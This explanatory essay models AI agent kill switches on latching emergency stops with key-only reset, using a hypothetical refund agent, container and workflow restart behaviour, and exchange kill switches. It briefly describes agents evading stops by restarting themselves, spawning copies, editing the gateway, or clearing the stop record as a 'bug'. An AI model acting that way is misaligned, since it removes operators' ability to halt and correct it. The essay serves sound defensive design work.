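# Latching emergency stops with key-only reset as a model for AI agent kill switches

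## Emergency stops, panic buttons and AI agents: the basic parts

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine with one action when there is danger, usually by pressing a red, mushroom-shaped button. The button latches, meaning it stays in after it is released, and the machine can't restart until someone deliberately resets the button. Many panic buttons also latch when pressed and need a key to reset.

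AI agents are AI models connected to tools and accounts so that their outputs become actions over many steps. The people who run them want a way to halt them fast, and any mechanism that does this is commonly called a "kill switch", whether or not the halt lasts. One possible design, copied from emergency stops and panic buttons, is a latching stop with a key-only reset, which keeps the agent halted until the holder of a particular key or credential ends the halt. Whether this would work depends on what those devices do and what an agent consists of.

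### A call for help and a cut in power

A panic alarm calls for help but does not stop anything itself. A cashier who presses the button under the counter sends a signal to a monitoring centre or sets off a siren, and the danger ends only if somebody comes. Hold-up alarms are almost always silent and usually need a key or special code to reset. The latch keeps the signal active after the cashier steps away, and the key prevents a robber who finds the button from cancelling it. Some panic alarms instead give the user a short time to cancel a false alarm.

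An emergency stop acts on the danger itself. The safety consultant Doug Nix (2011), in *Myth busting*, traces it to early factories, where a single waterwheel or steam engine drove all the machinery through overhead shafts, pulleys and belts. Stopping the engine stopped the whole factory, so builders needed a way to stop one machine quickly. Once a modern emergency stop cuts the power, the machine is harmless or becoming so, even if nobody responds.

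A latching stop with a key-only reset takes its power cut from the machine emergency stop, for which the main standard requires a deliberate manual reset, and its key from the panic alarm. A panic button has to remain effective against a hostile person in the same room, while an emergency stop has to remain effective despite haste, confusion, and a colleague at another control panel who cannot see the person caught in the rollers.

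### The stop sequence in ISO 13850

The main standard for emergency stops on machines is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets requirements for each stage of a stop, from pressing the button to restarting the machine.

A single human action starts an emergency stop. Under the standard, the decision to press must also "not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Whoever sees the danger should press at once, without working out what the stop will ruin, so the designer has to work that out beforehand.

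The stop then overrides every other function in every operating mode, except other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must be available at all times. It must end hazardous movements without further intervention and without creating new hazards, which can mean leaving some equipment on. For instance, if the stop cut power to a magnetic chuck, the workpiece it holds could fly off.

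After an emergency stop, start commands have no effect on the halted operations until the stop is reset. Only a person can reset it, by intentionally disengaging the device, for example by twisting the button or pulling it out. The reset must not start the machine, only permit a restart by a separate command. The operating instructions must call for an inspection before anyone resets the stop.

A simple circuit can make an emergency stop require a separate reset. In Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, where equipment makers answer a reader's question, Pam Horbacovsky Klancewicz of the automation firm Omron describes one for a motor powered through two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches). Pressing the emergency stop opens both contactors, and a relay checks that they have opened. Releasing the button does not restore power. Someone must also press a reset switch before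 the circuit allows a start.

ISO also asks designers to define each button's span of control, the part of the machinery that the button stops. The default is the whole machine. A designer may choose a smaller span where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly, provided that people at the button can tell what it covers. A machine needs no emergency stop if it is hand-held or if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

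The first edition of the emergency stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), required the button to hold the stop command by latching in, and allowed a reset only through a manual action on the device itself. It also barred a restart until every pressed button had been reset. The foreword to the second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), lists mandatory manual reset and mandatory mechanical latching as its significant changes, which makes the latch seem newer than it is. The 2015 edition is still current, though ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025.

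The EU's Machinery Regulation requires much the same sequence. The emergency stop device must sustain the stop command until somebody specifically overrides it, and disengaging the device must "only permit restarting". After an ordinary stoppage, however, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention, as long as this creates no hazard.

### Three ways of stopping

How the machine comes to rest is a separate matter from how the stop begins. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), distinguishes three stop categories:

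- **Category 0** removes power from the machine's actuators (its motors, cylinders and other sources of motion) immediately. Pulling the plug on a motor and waiting for it to run down is a category 0 stop.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on for as long as it takes to bring the machine to rest under control, and then removes it. A heavy flywheel needs this treatment, because the brakes may depend on the power.
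- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on. A normal production stop works this way, with the machine ready to start again at any point.

One machine can have all three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms. In a category 2 stop, an arm stays on its planned path as it slows down and keeps its drive power after it stops.

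An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and a risk assessment of the machine determines which. Cutting power immediately is not always safer. Zachary Stank of the components maker Phoenix Contact points out in Control Design that a large spinning drum that loses power at once may keep turning, and remain dangerous, for a long time. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves power available, so the machine can move without any further step. Where a machine needs a stop that leaves power available for operational reasons, the EU regulation requires something to monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

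AI agents are software throughout, so it matters whether an emergency stop can be software too. In the same set of answers, Klancewicz writes that the standards rule out touchscreen buttons as emergency stops, and Joe Torzillo of the switch maker EAO also says the device has to be a physical switch. Stank can imagine a software button on a dedicated safety network but knew of no product that offered one. Although machine builders are wary of a trigger that exists only on a screen, they already let electronics do the stopping. Dan Zachacki of Mitsubishi Electric describes a function called safe torque off, in which the drive's own electronics block the current that turns the motor, without contactors.

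### What an emergency stop leaves to guards and locks

ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary protective measure and forbids its use as a substitute for safeguards, because it depends on a person noticing a problem and acting. A timeline in the 1996 edition begins when someone becomes aware that a stop is necessary, and the machine keeps running until that person acts. A fence around a saw, or a gate that cuts the power when it opens, works without anyone noticing a problem. Nix calls safeguards proactive because they keep people away from the hazard, and the emergency stop reactive because it limits the harm once something has gone wrong.

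A person who climbs inside a machine to repair it needs lockout, because the emergency stop does not protect them. In lockout, a worker puts a lock on a device that physically blocks the energy supply, such as a circuit breaker or a valve. OSHA, the United States workplace safety regulator, has a rule on this, and J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* applies it to emergency stops. Under the rule, push buttons and other parts of a control circuit do not count as energy-isolating devices, so pressing one does not amount to lockout. The button signals the control system to remove power, whereas a locked breaker keeps power from reaching the machine whatever the control system does. ISO similarly says in a note that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

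According to Nix, emergency stop buttons with locking devices were not uncommon in the 1990s. The locks let a worker keep others from resetting the stop during maintenance. By 2011 no current standard allowed this use. This is a warning for anyone who wants to put a key on a stop, because a lock on the button controls who may end the halt but does not strengthen the halt itself.

### An agent that handles refunds

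Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent in this example has the parts that agents commonly have.

The agent's central part is the **model**, which takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot move money on its own. The **harness** is the ordinary software around the model, which runs it, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. This agent has four **tools**: one looks up orders, one issues refunds through an outside payment company, one sends emails and one writes notes. Each of the first three needs a **credential**, a password or token that lets whoever holds it use the relevant account. The notes go into a **memory**, a file that is kept from one run to the next. A **scheduler** starts a new run every ten minutes. The agent can also start **sub-agents**, which are further agents that take on part of the work.

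The scheduler starts the harness at nine o'clock. The harness gives the model its instructions, the notes from earlier runs and a new message from a customer, who writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photograph. The model requests an order lookup. The harness runs it with the credential for the order database and returns a record of one kettle, delivered on Tuesday. The model then requests a sub-agent to examine the photograph, and the sub-agent reports a crack. The model requests a £40 refund, which the harness sends to the payment company with the shop's token, and the payment company queues the transfer. The model drafts an email to the customer and adds the note "cracked kettles, accept" to the memory. The run then ends, and no part of the agent computes anything for the next few minutes, although the agent is still in service.

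Now suppose that in later runs the agent takes the note to mean that every complaint about a kettle deserves a full refund. By eleven o'clock it has paid two hundred people, some of whom had only asked where their parcel was. A supervisor notices and wants to stop the agent.

A supervisor hitting the red button on a saw can see what needs to stop. The refund agent has no single part to stop. If the supervisor kills the current run, the scheduler starts another at ten past, and a sub-agent may still be working through a batch of photographs. Another company's computers handle the transfers already in the queue, and the bad note stays in memory, where the next run can read it.

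Another difference is that the machine in the ISO 13850 sequence is passive while people press the stop, reset it and restart the machine. The refund agent has tools and credentials that might let it change its own schedule or start a copy of itself, depending on what they reach. Machine law has begun to address this. For machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation on EUR-Lex requires control systems that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It also requires manufacturers to prevent changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine itself generates, where these could create a hazard. It doesn't specify how to build a control system that a capable agent cannot alter.

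The supervisor's problem can be used to test which parts of the emergency stop have a working counterpart in the refund agent. A part counts as working if the shop can trigger a stop during normal operation and then confirm the result from records that the agent cannot edit.

| Part of the stop | On a machine | Test on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One push on a button | One action by a supervisor halts the agent, whatever it is doing and without its cooperation |
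| Held state | The button stays in and start commands have no effect | The scheduler passes its next ten start times and no run begins |
| What the stop cuts off | Power to the actuators | The payment company receives no new refund request from the agent or any sub-agent |
| Reset key | A person disengages the button by hand | Only a named person can end the stop, using a credential that the agent cannot reach, and ending it starts nothing |
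| Check before restart | A person inspects the machine | A person has compared the refunds with the orders, and read the memory, before giving the start command |

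## Keeping an agent stopped after the stop is triggered

A supervisor who stops the refund agent expects it to stay stopped, even after the shop's servers reboot. On a machine, the stop button stays in once pressed. An agent needs a record of the stop in software, and much of the software around an agent is there to keep programs running, so it may restart the agent.

### The latch as a rule

A latch stores a single yes-or-no fact, in this case whether the stop is held. One rule updates it from each moment to the next:

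*held next = triggered now, or (held now and not reset now)*

Another rule decides whether the system may run:

*may run = no stop held, and a start command since the last reset*

Makers of industrial controllers supply the first rule as a ready-made block. CODESYS's *SR (FB)* implements it in one line, `Q1 := SET1 OR (NOT RESET AND Q1)`, where Q1 is the stored fact. Beckhoff's *RS* is similar, but gives reset priority.

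| Trigger | Reset | Held now | Held next if the trigger wins | Held next if the reset wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | either | no | no |
| yes | no | either | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | either | **yes** | **no** |

The two blocks differ only when trigger and reset arrive together. Suppose one worker resets an earlier stop just as another sees a hand in the rollers and presses the button. If the reset takes priority, the machine can start with the hand inside, whereas if the trigger does, somebody has to reset the machine again. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex likewise gives stop controls priority over start controls, and once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

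A program can give the wrong command priority even if the block itself is correct. In the sample program in Rockwell Automation's *SR*, the start command goes to the input that takes priority, and the stop command goes to the other. The sample illustrates a general-purpose memory block, not an emergency stop, but if someone copied it into an agent's controls, a repeated start command could keep the agent running despite a stop command.

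A stuck reset can clear a stop even if the trigger has priority. If someone triggers the stop by clicking on a web page while the reset signal is stuck on, the stop lasts only as long as the click. The system therefore has to respond to a change in the reset signal, not to the signal staying on. The emergency stop block in Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* responds only when the reset signal switches on, whereas the standard it follows, ISO 13849-1, specifies the moment the signal switches off. Under either rule, a jammed reset button can't keep cancelling stops.

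### How machines remember a stop

A machine's emergency stop button records the stop mechanically, by latching in place when pressed. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) refers designers to a product standard for buttons with a mechanical latch, and calls for switches with "direct opening action", in which the push forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, even if they have stuck together. EU law also rules out a button that can latch without triggering a stop. Because the button's position both causes the stop and records it, the record can't differ from the stop itself. In software the two can easily differ, for example when a dashboard shows an agent as stopped while one of its jobs is still running.

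A latched button needs no electricity to stay pressed, but the controller connected to it may lose its memory in a power cut. A restart inhibit keeps the machine stopped when power returns. Schneider Electric's block has two restart inhibit settings. One requires a manual reset after the safety controller starts up, and the other requires one after someone releases the button. Designers can turn either off, but Schneider Electric makes them responsible for that choice.

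The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) prohibits a machine from starting unexpectedly when its power supply fails or comes back. The newer regulation extends this rule to network connections, which makes it better suited to software.

### Why ending a process is not a latch

Engineers usually stop a program by killing its process, the running instance of the program. This leaves no record that the program should stay stopped, and several kinds of ordinary software will restart it.

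Process supervisors restart programs that have stopped. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, runs programs in containers, which it groups into units called Pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the default policy is to restart a container after any termination, even if the program finished without an error. When a container keeps failing, the delay between restarts grows from 10 seconds to at most five minutes. A loop regularly compares what is running with what the operators have asked for and corrects any difference. Killing a process doesn't change what the operators have asked for, so the loop restarts the process as it would after a crash.

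Deleting the whole Pod may not keep the agent stopped either. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* describes a controller that keeps a set number of Pods running and replaces any that someone deletes or takes out of service for debugging. An engineer who sets a faulty agent aside to study it could therefore end up with a new copy running in its place.

Operators can choose a policy of never restarting containers, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, containers may still run again unexpectedly after a loss of state.

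Docker, another system for running containers, has two restart policies that keep a container down after someone stops it by hand. They differ in what happens when Docker's own background service restarts, for instance after a reboot. The policy "always" starts the container again, while "unless-stopped" leaves it down, as Docker's *Start containers automatically* explains.

Workflow engines such as Temporal finish interrupted jobs. Temporal logs every step of a job, and after a crash it uses the log to rebuild the job and continue "as if the failure never occurred". The logged steps can include calls to a language model, and when the job resumes, Temporal reuses the recorded answers instead of calling the model again. If the refund agent's model had approved thirty refunds before somebody killed the process, the engine could go on paying them without another decision by the model.

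By default, Temporal also retries a failed step without limit, at intervals that grow from one second to 100 seconds. Suppose the shop stops refunds by blocking its connection to the payment company for an hour. The pending refund fails repeatedly during that hour, then goes through within about 100 seconds after the shop restores the connection.

Schedulers start new runs at set times, regardless of how the last run ended. Operators can suspend a schedule, but suspending a Kubernetes CronJob, which starts jobs on a schedule, does not stop jobs that have already started.

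### Holds that restart the work when they end

Some of these systems do have a lasting hold. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* stops the engine from handing out new tasks for a job until someone unpauses it, and records who paused the job and why. Kubernetes' *KEP-2232*, a design proposal for suspending jobs, goes further by deleting a job's active Pods and creating no new ones until someone resumes the job. It also lets users create a job in a suspended state.

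These holds satisfy the first rule of the latch but not the second, because releasing them restarts the work, like an emergency stop button that starts the motor when someone twists it to release it. Unpausing a Temporal job lets the waiting steps proceed. A suspended schedule can be worse, since Kubernetes counts every start time that passes during the suspension as a missed job. Unless the operators have set a deadline for late starts, Kubernetes schedules the missed jobs immediately when the suspension ends. It stops doing this only after more than 100 missed start times, which takes nearly 17 hours on the refund agent's ten-minute schedule.

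### Stopping the refund agent with and without a latch

Suppose the shop runs the refund agent's harness on Kubernetes and uses Temporal to pay refunds in batches. The supervisor kills the harness after the agent has sent twelve of the thirty refunds in a batch.

After the supervisor ends the process, Kubernetes restarts the harness within seconds, and Temporal rebuilds the batch from its log and sends the thirteenth refund. The sub-agent, which runs in a separate container, never stopped, and the scheduler starts the next run on time. The shop keeps paying the wrong people with almost no interruption.

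Suppose the supervisor's stop button writes "stopped" to a record outside the agent before it kills the harness. Every tool request from the agent and its sub-agents goes through a separate program, the gateway, which checks the record each time and refuses the request while the stop is in force. The program that launches new runs checks the same record.

| Route by which the agent could resume | After a kill alone | After a kill with a latch |
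|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes restarts the harness | The agent is working again within seconds | The harness starts, but the gateway refuses its requests |
| Temporal resumes the batch | The thirteenth refund goes out | Temporal keeps trying and the gateway keeps refusing |
| A sub-agent is still running | It carries on | Its next tool request fails |
| The scheduler reaches ten past eleven | A new run begins | No run begins |
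| The servers reboot overnight | The harness and the schedule come back | The record is still on disk, so the stop holds |
| A colleague notices the agent is down and starts it | The agent runs | The start command has no effect |
| The supervisor ends the stop the next morning | There is no stop to end | Waiting refunds go out at once, unless the shop deals with them first |

A gateway that only checks whether a stop is being held would let the old refunds through the next morning, just as a Temporal unpause would. One remedy is to number the start commands. Every job carries the number of the command it began under, and the gateway accepts only the current number. Resetting the stop doesn't start anything, so the supervisor restarts the agent with a new start command. If the old batch began under start 41 and the new command is start 42, the gateway refuses the batch's remaining refunds,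 and a person can then decide which of them to pay.

The latch blocks only requests that go through the gateway. It doesn't recall transfers that the payment company has already queued, or stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere with its own credentials.

### The kill switch at the Cboe Futures Exchange

Futures exchanges already use a software stop of this kind, because a faulty trading program can place many orders before anyone intervenes. Cboe (2025) sets out the rules for the one at its Cboe Futures Exchange. Either the trading firm that sends the orders or the clearing firm responsible for its trades can activate the stop, through a web page or a programming interface. The exchange then rejects every new order under the trading firm's identifier, whichever connection it arrives on, and returns a code that gives the reason. The firm that activates the stop can choose whether it covers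 futures, options or both, and whether the exchange also cancels orders already waiting.

The exchange enforces the block in its own system, without relying on the trading program. If the program crashes, restarts and keeps sending the same order, the exchange will reject it each time. The gateway in the refund example works the same way.

The switch is weaker at keeping the stop in place. Under Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, the exchange rejects orders until someone resets the switch or the system restarts for the next trading segment, "whichever comes first". A firm can't reset the switch alone and has to contact the exchange's trade desk, but the scheduled restart requires no such contact. If a trading program goes wrong an hour before the segment ends, the block lasts about an hour, whether or not anyone has repaired the program. FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill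 Switch” functionality via Secure Web API* reported the same limit in 2021, when the exchange extended the switch to its programming interface and the block still would not persist from one trading day to the next.

Under Cboe's *Resetting Kill Switches*, only the trade desk can reset a switch that a clearing firm activated. But a trading firm that activated the switch itself can also clear it by adding a reset instruction to its next order, an option Cboe added to its specification in June 2021. This combines the reset and the restart in one message, whereas ISO 13850 keeps them separate. A trading program that can write orders could presumably include the reset instruction too. The exchange accepts at most one reset per second for each product, which protects its systems from too many messages but doesn't give anyone time to inspect anything.

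### Requirements for an agent's latch

The record of the stop has to survive anything that restarts the agent, including crashes, reboots, software updates and the end of the day. It belongs in durable storage outside the agent's process, and it shouldn't expire. If a business wants its agent running again the next morning, a person can reset the stop then.

Something outside the model has to check the record before every action. Schneider Electric requires a safety controller to process the emergency stop signal in every cycle of its program, and for an agent the equivalent of a cycle is one tool request. Checking only at the start of each run would not stop a run already under way. A stop can still arrive between the check and the request, so each sub-agent working in parallel may take one more action. The system should also refuse new actions before cleaning up old ones, because refusing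 is quicker. With the *Kill Switch* on CME Group's exchanges, blocking new orders takes less than a second, while cancelling existing ones can take longer.

If the gateway can't read the record, it should refuse the request. This is easier to get right if the record is a permission to run rather than an order to stop. Suppose the shop marks a stop by creating a file called "stop", and the gateway refuses requests while that file exists. A failed disk, a mistyped folder name or an accidental deletion could then release the agent. If the file is instead a permission to run, each of those faults halts the agent. The European Union's 2006 machinery directive required machines with wireless controls to stop automatically when they no longer received correct signals. The newer regulation on EUR-Lex requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified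 time. An agent's permission could likewise lapse after a minute unless a separate service renews it.

Halting by default means that a fault in that one service stops every agent that depends on it. This does little harm with refunds, because customers just wait a little longer. It does more harm when an agent is halfway through moving a company's files. The shop can limit the damage by treating an outage differently from an emergency stop. When the record becomes readable again and shows that nobody has stopped the agent, the agent can resume work, as an automatic machine can after an ordinary stoppage.

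The agent may read the stop record, and there is little harm in letting it trigger a stop, but its credentials must not let it reset the stop or otherwise change the record. It must not be able to change the gateway or its settings either, because it could then bypass the stop by editing the check. EU law requires similar protection for a machine's safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and requires the machine to keep evidence of any intervention in its software. The precaution is worthwhile even for an agent with no tendency to resist being stopped. If the shop also has a coding agent that repairs failing jobs, that agent might find hundreds of refused refund requests in the logs, trace them to the stop record, and clear it as a bug.

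## What a stop has to cut off in an agent

An emergency stop on a saw cuts power to the one motor that drives the blade. An agent depends on a model, a running program, accounts, a network, chips and electricity, which often belong to different companies. Cutting off any one of these leaves something else running.

### Six layers with different owners

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts the possible cuts into levels, from the physical infrastructure an AI system runs on to the software and communications that let it act. At each level, at least one party has the technical control to make the cut, and that party may not be the technology's developer or owner. Cuts at any level can be narrow or broad. An operator can block one network address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

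Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, lists six similar sites and explains where a halt at each one fails. Applied to the refund agent, with credentials as a layer of their own, the two accounts give roughly this picture:

| Layer | Who controls it | What keeps running after the cut | What else the cut disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model's provider, or the shop through its access key | The harness, with any tool requests the model has already made | Other programs that use the same key, or every customer if the provider withdraws the model |
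| Harness process | The shop, or the cloud company whose servers it rents | Sub-agents in other containers, and any copy that starts elsewhere | Other jobs in the same process, and records it hasn't saved |
| Credentials | The payment company, and whoever runs each of the other accounts | The model and harness, which can still use the remaining accounts | Any other program that shares the credential |
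| Network | The shop, its cloud company, or the company receiving the traffic | The agent's work on its own computer | Everything else on that connection, possibly including the monitoring |
| Chips | The data centre that runs the model | The harness, on its ordinary server | Other customers' work on the same chips |
| Power | The data centre or its electricity supplier | Anything at another site, such as the payment company's queue | Everyone who uses the building |

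Withdrawing a model can cut off far more users than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A shop that wants to stop one agent can revoke that agent's access key instead. But refunds the model has already approved can still go out, and some harnesses switch to a second model when the first stops answering.

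An agent's credentials are the closest equivalent to the power supply of a machine's motor. Without the credential for the email account, the harness can't send an email, whatever the model writes. Revoking a credential resembles safe torque off, because both leave the rest of the system on.

Revoking a credential doesn't always cut off access immediately. Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it, so a token with an hour left may work for another hour. An agent with administrative rights may also be able to create new accounts for itself.

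Cutting the network connection is useful to a company targeted by an agent because the company can do it without knowing whose agent it is. But this does not stop the agent, which may find another connection or another target.

Cutting the power is simple if one company controls the building. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but he thinks doing this worldwide would be almost impossible. A power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

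Several proposals would build the stop into the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 report, lists chip kill switches and limits on connections between chips among the controls for data centres. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a similar design to Hall, in which each chip stops unless a message from the authorities arrives every minute. This design applies the lapsing permission from the refund example to hardware. It might suit a dangerous model that fills a data centre, but it would be a poor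 way to stop one shop's refunds.

### Commercial kill switches

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that companies already sell stops for some of these layers and that some customers are asking their AI suppliers for them.

MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, says its Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft also claims the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

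The security company CrowdStrike (2026) says its AI Kill Switch gives customers quick control over access to AI models. It calls the product a foundation for coordinated containment of agents, which is a more modest claim than saying the product already contains them.

Unleash sells feature flags, settings that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. It says that if an agent starts issuing unintended refunds, a flag can disable it in one action. Unleash treats an agent that escapes its test environment as a separate problem.

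These are the vendors' own descriptions. The layer each product acts on gives a better idea of what it could miss. A feature flag affects only the code that checks it, so a sub-agent running different code would carry on. Cutting off access to the model wouldn't cancel a tool request the model has already made. Blocking credentials covers more of the refund problem, provided the product has a record of every credential the agent can use.

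### How much one button should stop

An emergency stop's default span of control is the whole machine. But an agent has no obvious boundary, so the shop has to decide what its stop button covers.

The smallest useful span is the refund tool. With only that tool blocked, the agent could still tell customers where their parcels are. But the bad note about kettles would still be in its memory, and it might keep promising refunds that the gateway blocks. A button that stopped every agent in the shop would prevent this, but it would also halt agents that have nothing to do with refunds. A sensible span is the refund agent with all its tools, scheduled runs and sub-agents.

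For the stop to cover sub-agents, each one needs an identifier, set up in advance, that links it to the agent that started it. The gateway can then refuse requests from the whole group. If a sub-agent has its own credential and no such link, someone has to find it during the emergency. The shop may also send photographs to another company's agent to examine. The shop can't halt that agent, but it can cancel the work, refuse the results and withdraw any access it has granted.

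Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone about to order a shutdown ask where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention, and how someone will verify that it worked. These questions work well for a government dealing with an unfamiliar system, but they don't suit an emergency stop, which a supervisor should press without first working out the effects. The shop can answer most of them in advance for its own agents, so the supervisor needs only one clearly labeled button. Engineers can narrow the stop later if it covers too much.

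### The escalator, the chemical plant and the railway

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, according to what makes each one difficult.

The simplest emergency stop is the button beside an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone can press the button, and stopping is generally safe. An abrupt stop can still throw riders off balance, so some escalators slow down gradually for ordinary stops.

A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, can be more dangerous to stop than to run. While running, it keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may release them. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set order. Automatic systems can also bring it to a defined safe state, and are commonly designed to move it towards that state if power or a signal fails.

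On a railway, a stopped train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A modern passenger alarm may alert the driver instead of stopping the train between stations, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

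The fourth kind is agentic AI, where several companies each control part of the system and halting one part may leave the rest running. Perez argues that agentic AI combines the difficulties of the other three kinds, so a stop may have to be safe, sequenced, authenticated and coordinated at once. Unlike an escalator, plant or train, an agent can also model the stop and work around it.

The refund agent supports part of this argument. It has the railway's problem in full, because the payment company, the sub-agents and the customers all keep acting after the shop stops the harness. Someone has to pass the stop along to them. It also has a worse version of the escalator's problem, because a passer-by can see a trapped rider but a wrong refund looks like any other.

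The comparison with a process plant is weaker. Heat and pressure don't build up when a refund is paused, and the main effect of an hour's delay is that customers wait an hour. Half-finished transactions do need handling in the right order, but they aren't a physical hazard. The comparison would be much closer for an agent that runs a chemical plant or holds large trading positions while prices move.

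The shop can also block every tool request at once if they all go through one gateway, whereas a railway can't stop every train without regard to where each one is. So an agent can combine the difficulties of all three older kinds, as Perez says, but how far it does depends on its tools and who controls them. A shop can avoid some of the difficulty by giving the agent fewer accounts and a single route to them.

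### A safe state for the refund agent

A saw is safe once its blade stops, but harm that an agent started can continue after the agent has stopped. Cutting off the wrong thing can also make matters worse.

Perez describes a disaster that followed the shutdown of a parked train's locomotive. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Hand brakes and air brakes together held the train, but the air brakes needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the hand brakes couldn't hold the train alone. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

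The shop could make a similar mistake if the supervisor revoked its only credential for the payment company. The agent couldn't send any more refunds, but the shop couldn't use that credential to cancel the transfers already in the queue either. The shop needs a separate credential for cleaning up, which the agent never holds.

A stop can also leave a refund half-finished. Suppose the supervisor kills the harness just after it sends a £40 refund but before the payment company replies. The shop's records show no completed refund, although the customer may have the money. If the job later resumes, it may pay the customer twice. A common remedy is to give every refund a unique reference and have the payment company pay only once per reference.

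A stop can't unsend emails the agent has already sent. If the agent has told a customer that a £40 refund is on its way and the gateway then blocks it, the shop has to pay anyway or write to the customer again. Perez calls such effects a blind spot because no cut at any layer can undo a sent message, a placed order or a changed record.

This agent is therefore in a safe state only when its process has halted, nothing can start a new refund or send a new email, and the shop knows the outcome of every refund already sent. Someone must also take over the queued transfers and the promises to customers.

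### Abrupt and orderly stops

The three stop categories for machines can be carried over to the refund agent:

- **Category 0:** the shop revokes the credentials and kills the harness and sub-agents immediately, whatever they are doing.
- **Category 1:** the gateway refuses every new request at once, but allows perhaps 30 seconds for replies to requests already sent. It records the replies, and the shop then revokes the credentials and ends the processes.
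- **Category 2:** the harness pauses with its credentials still valid, ready to continue.

A Category 2 stop suits an ordinary pause, for example while someone checks a customer's complaint. It is unsuitable for an emergency, just as it is on a machine.

For refunds, category 1 is better than category 0. The agent has paid two hundred people in two hours, fewer than two a minute on average, so few requests are likely to be awaiting a reply when the supervisor presses the button. Waiting for those replies allows no new refunds and leaves fewer payments whose outcome is unknown.

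The model should take no further part once the stop begins. If the shop asked the agent to tidy up after itself, it would do so with the same bad note in its memory. Ordinary software should wind the work down within a fixed time limit, so that a payment company that never replies can't delay the stop indefinitely.

An orderly stop matters most when an agent has left something open between two steps. Suppose another agent, which maintains the shop's website, is replacing the login check. It turns off the old check, installs a new one and turns that on. An abrupt stop after the first step could leave every customer's account open to strangers, whereas an orderly stop would restore the old check first. But if an agent is sending customer data to an outsider, more data leaks during an orderly stop, so the shop should cut the connection at once. Whether an abrupt or orderly stop is better depends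 on the agent's tools, so the shop can choose before the agent goes into service, as machine designers do with a risk assessment.

Experts, companies and governments have begun to ask for more than a way to halt agents. An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus on AI safety, whose companion report on agents sets out ten principles. One of them, interruptibility, means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with these controls. Developers should put the controls outside the agent's own reasoning and provide a range of responses, from slowing the agent down to isolating or terminating it. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should also reverse the agent's effects where necessary.

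Reversing an agent's actions is the hardest part of this principle to meet. A machine's emergency stop does not repair the damage the machine has already done. Software can restore a file from a backup or cancel a transfer that is still in a queue, but once a customer has the money, the shop can only ask for it back.

### When every cut has to work

A stop that needs several cuts is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose the refund agent has accounts with five companies and there is no gateway, so the shop has to get each company to revoke a credential. Each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at one company makes a failure at another no more likely. The chance that all five succeed is:

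*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77*

So the stop closes every account in about 77% of emergencies. To raise that to 95%, the shop would need each cut to succeed about 99% of the time.

If all five cuts instead block the same route and any one of them is enough, the stop fails only when all five fail. With independent failures, this would happen about once in 3.2 million attempts (0.05 to the fifth power). Shops should not rely on that figure, because if the supervisor makes all five cuts from one dashboard, a fault in the dashboard could defeat them together. Backup cuts give much more protection when they have separate controls and passwords.

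This is a reason for the shop to send every tool request through one gateway and to keep a second, independent way to block the most dangerous tool. The payment company could provide the second by letting the shop freeze refunds by phone.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

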